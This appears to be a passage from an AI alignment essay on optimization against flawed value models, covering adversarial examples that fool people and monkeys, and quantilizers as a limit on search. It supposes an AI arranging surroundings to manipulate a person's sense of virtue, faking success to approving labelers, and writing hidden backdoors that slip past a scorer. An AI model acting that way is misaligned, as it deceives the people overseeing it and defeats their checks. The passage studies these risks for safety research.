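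Games show how a reliable judgment can correct a learned evaluator. *Magical Categories* mocks the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. A commenter in the 2022 discussion noted that the game-playing program AlphaZero learns in roughly this way. Another replied that it learns from games against itself, and that search was a major component of its predecessor AlphaGo. AlphaZero's search favors positions that a learned evaluator scores highly, but every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under fixed rules, and this result corrects the evaluator on the positions that the search preferred. A model of human values has no final result to learn from, only more human judgments. Even in games, self-play doesn't remove every weakness, since KataGo, a strong Go program trained mainly in this way, is still vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

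The wider dispute about AI risk continued in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of an AI company, replied that November and described the book as the closest thing there is to a canonical case for AI doom.

### Human judgment under the same search

If human judgment is the standard, it matters whether it has strange maxima too. Davis reports an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who altered photographs to change the answers of robust classifiers. The changes had a length of at most 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The altered pictures also changed the answers of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same length did not.

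Encouragingly, this result shows that robust training can bring a classifier close to human perception. It also reveals a weakness in human perception, because a search through the classifier found changes that mislead people at a glance.

Experiments on monkeys support the same conclusion. Researchers altered a picture of a dog until some neurons in a monkey's visual cortex responded to it as more like a pressure gauge than any real picture of a pressure gauge. The neurons were about as susceptible to such changes as the units of a robustly trained network. A commenter on this work imagined an AI that arranges a person's surroundings to excite the parts of the brain that detect virtue. The result would seem extremely virtuous to that person and to nobody else. The commenter suggested optimizing the median response of a hundred people instead, in the hope that their weaknesses would cancel.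 That could work for weaknesses that differ from person to person, but shared ones would remain, just as an ensemble of reward models keeps any error that all its members make.

Someone else asked whether this makes the problem easier, since a machine's concept of good would only have to be as robust as a person's. It would if the machine searched no harder than people do. But human values have never guided a search by something much more capable than a human, so their record is little evidence of how robust they would be in one.

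Values are also harder to judge than faces. People agree almost perfectly on what a face is but much less on what a good world is, and they can misjudge a plan far more easily than a face. In the 2022 exchange, the commenter who gave the essay example imagined replacing the learned scorer with many perfect human labelers. An AI that searched for outcomes they would approve of might still fake success convincingly. To prevent this, faking success would have to be at least as hard as achieving it, which is harder to guarantee for more ambitious tasks.

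### Quantilizers: limiting the search

A review of Grace's 2019 post objects that its question, how fragile value is, leaves out how hard the AI optimizes. Two systems with the same flawed model of human values can behave very differently if one searches for the best option and the other accepts a good one. Jessica Taylor made this idea precise in *Quantilizers* (2016).

A quantilizer needs a score, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the plans competent people would propose.

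1. Draw a large number of actions from the base distribution.
2. Score them all.
3. Keep the fraction q with the highest scores.
4. Choose one of these at random and carry it out.

The quantilizer samples from the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer over everything that distribution can produce as q approaches 0.

Its safety guarantee doesn't depend on the score being right. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/q. So if c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

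expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose one action in a million from the base distribution causes a disaster. With q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. It reaches that limit if the scorer puts every disastrous action in the top hundredth.

The table shows what a smaller q buys if scores in the base distribution are Gaussian.

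| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | no guarantee |

Going from a hundredth to a millionth less than doubles the average score, but it removes the guarantee. If the scores had heavy tails, the gain would be larger, but there would also be more reason to distrust high scores.

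Picking the best of 100 samples has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, because it also can't make any action more than 100 times as probable. With Gaussian scores, its average is only 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. This fits a theorem by Taylor that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score among all methods that guarantee at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm, whatever the harm may be.

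A quantilizer almost never chooses plans that are extremely rare in its base distribution. If people would propose a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. It can reliably match what people produce on an unusually good day, but it can't reliably find a solution far beyond that. The commenter who thought that good futures look strange would regard this as a fatal flaw.

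The guarantee also weakens with use. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent actions is 63 percent. The guarantee weakens faster if every step of a long plan is quantilized separately. With q = 0.01, two steps can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as probable as before, and three steps a particular sequence a million times as probable. A designer can avoid this by drawing and scoring whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution of them.

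Finding a trustworthy base distribution may be the hardest part. If one in a hundred actions in that distribution is disastrous, q = 0.01 guarantees nothing. A model trained to imitate people will also imitate their rare bad behavior. According to a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a model whose training data include entries to a contest for deliberately obscure code will give some small probability to writing a program with a hidden backdoor. If the scorer fails to detect the backdoor and gives the program a high score, that outcome can become up to 1/q times as likely.
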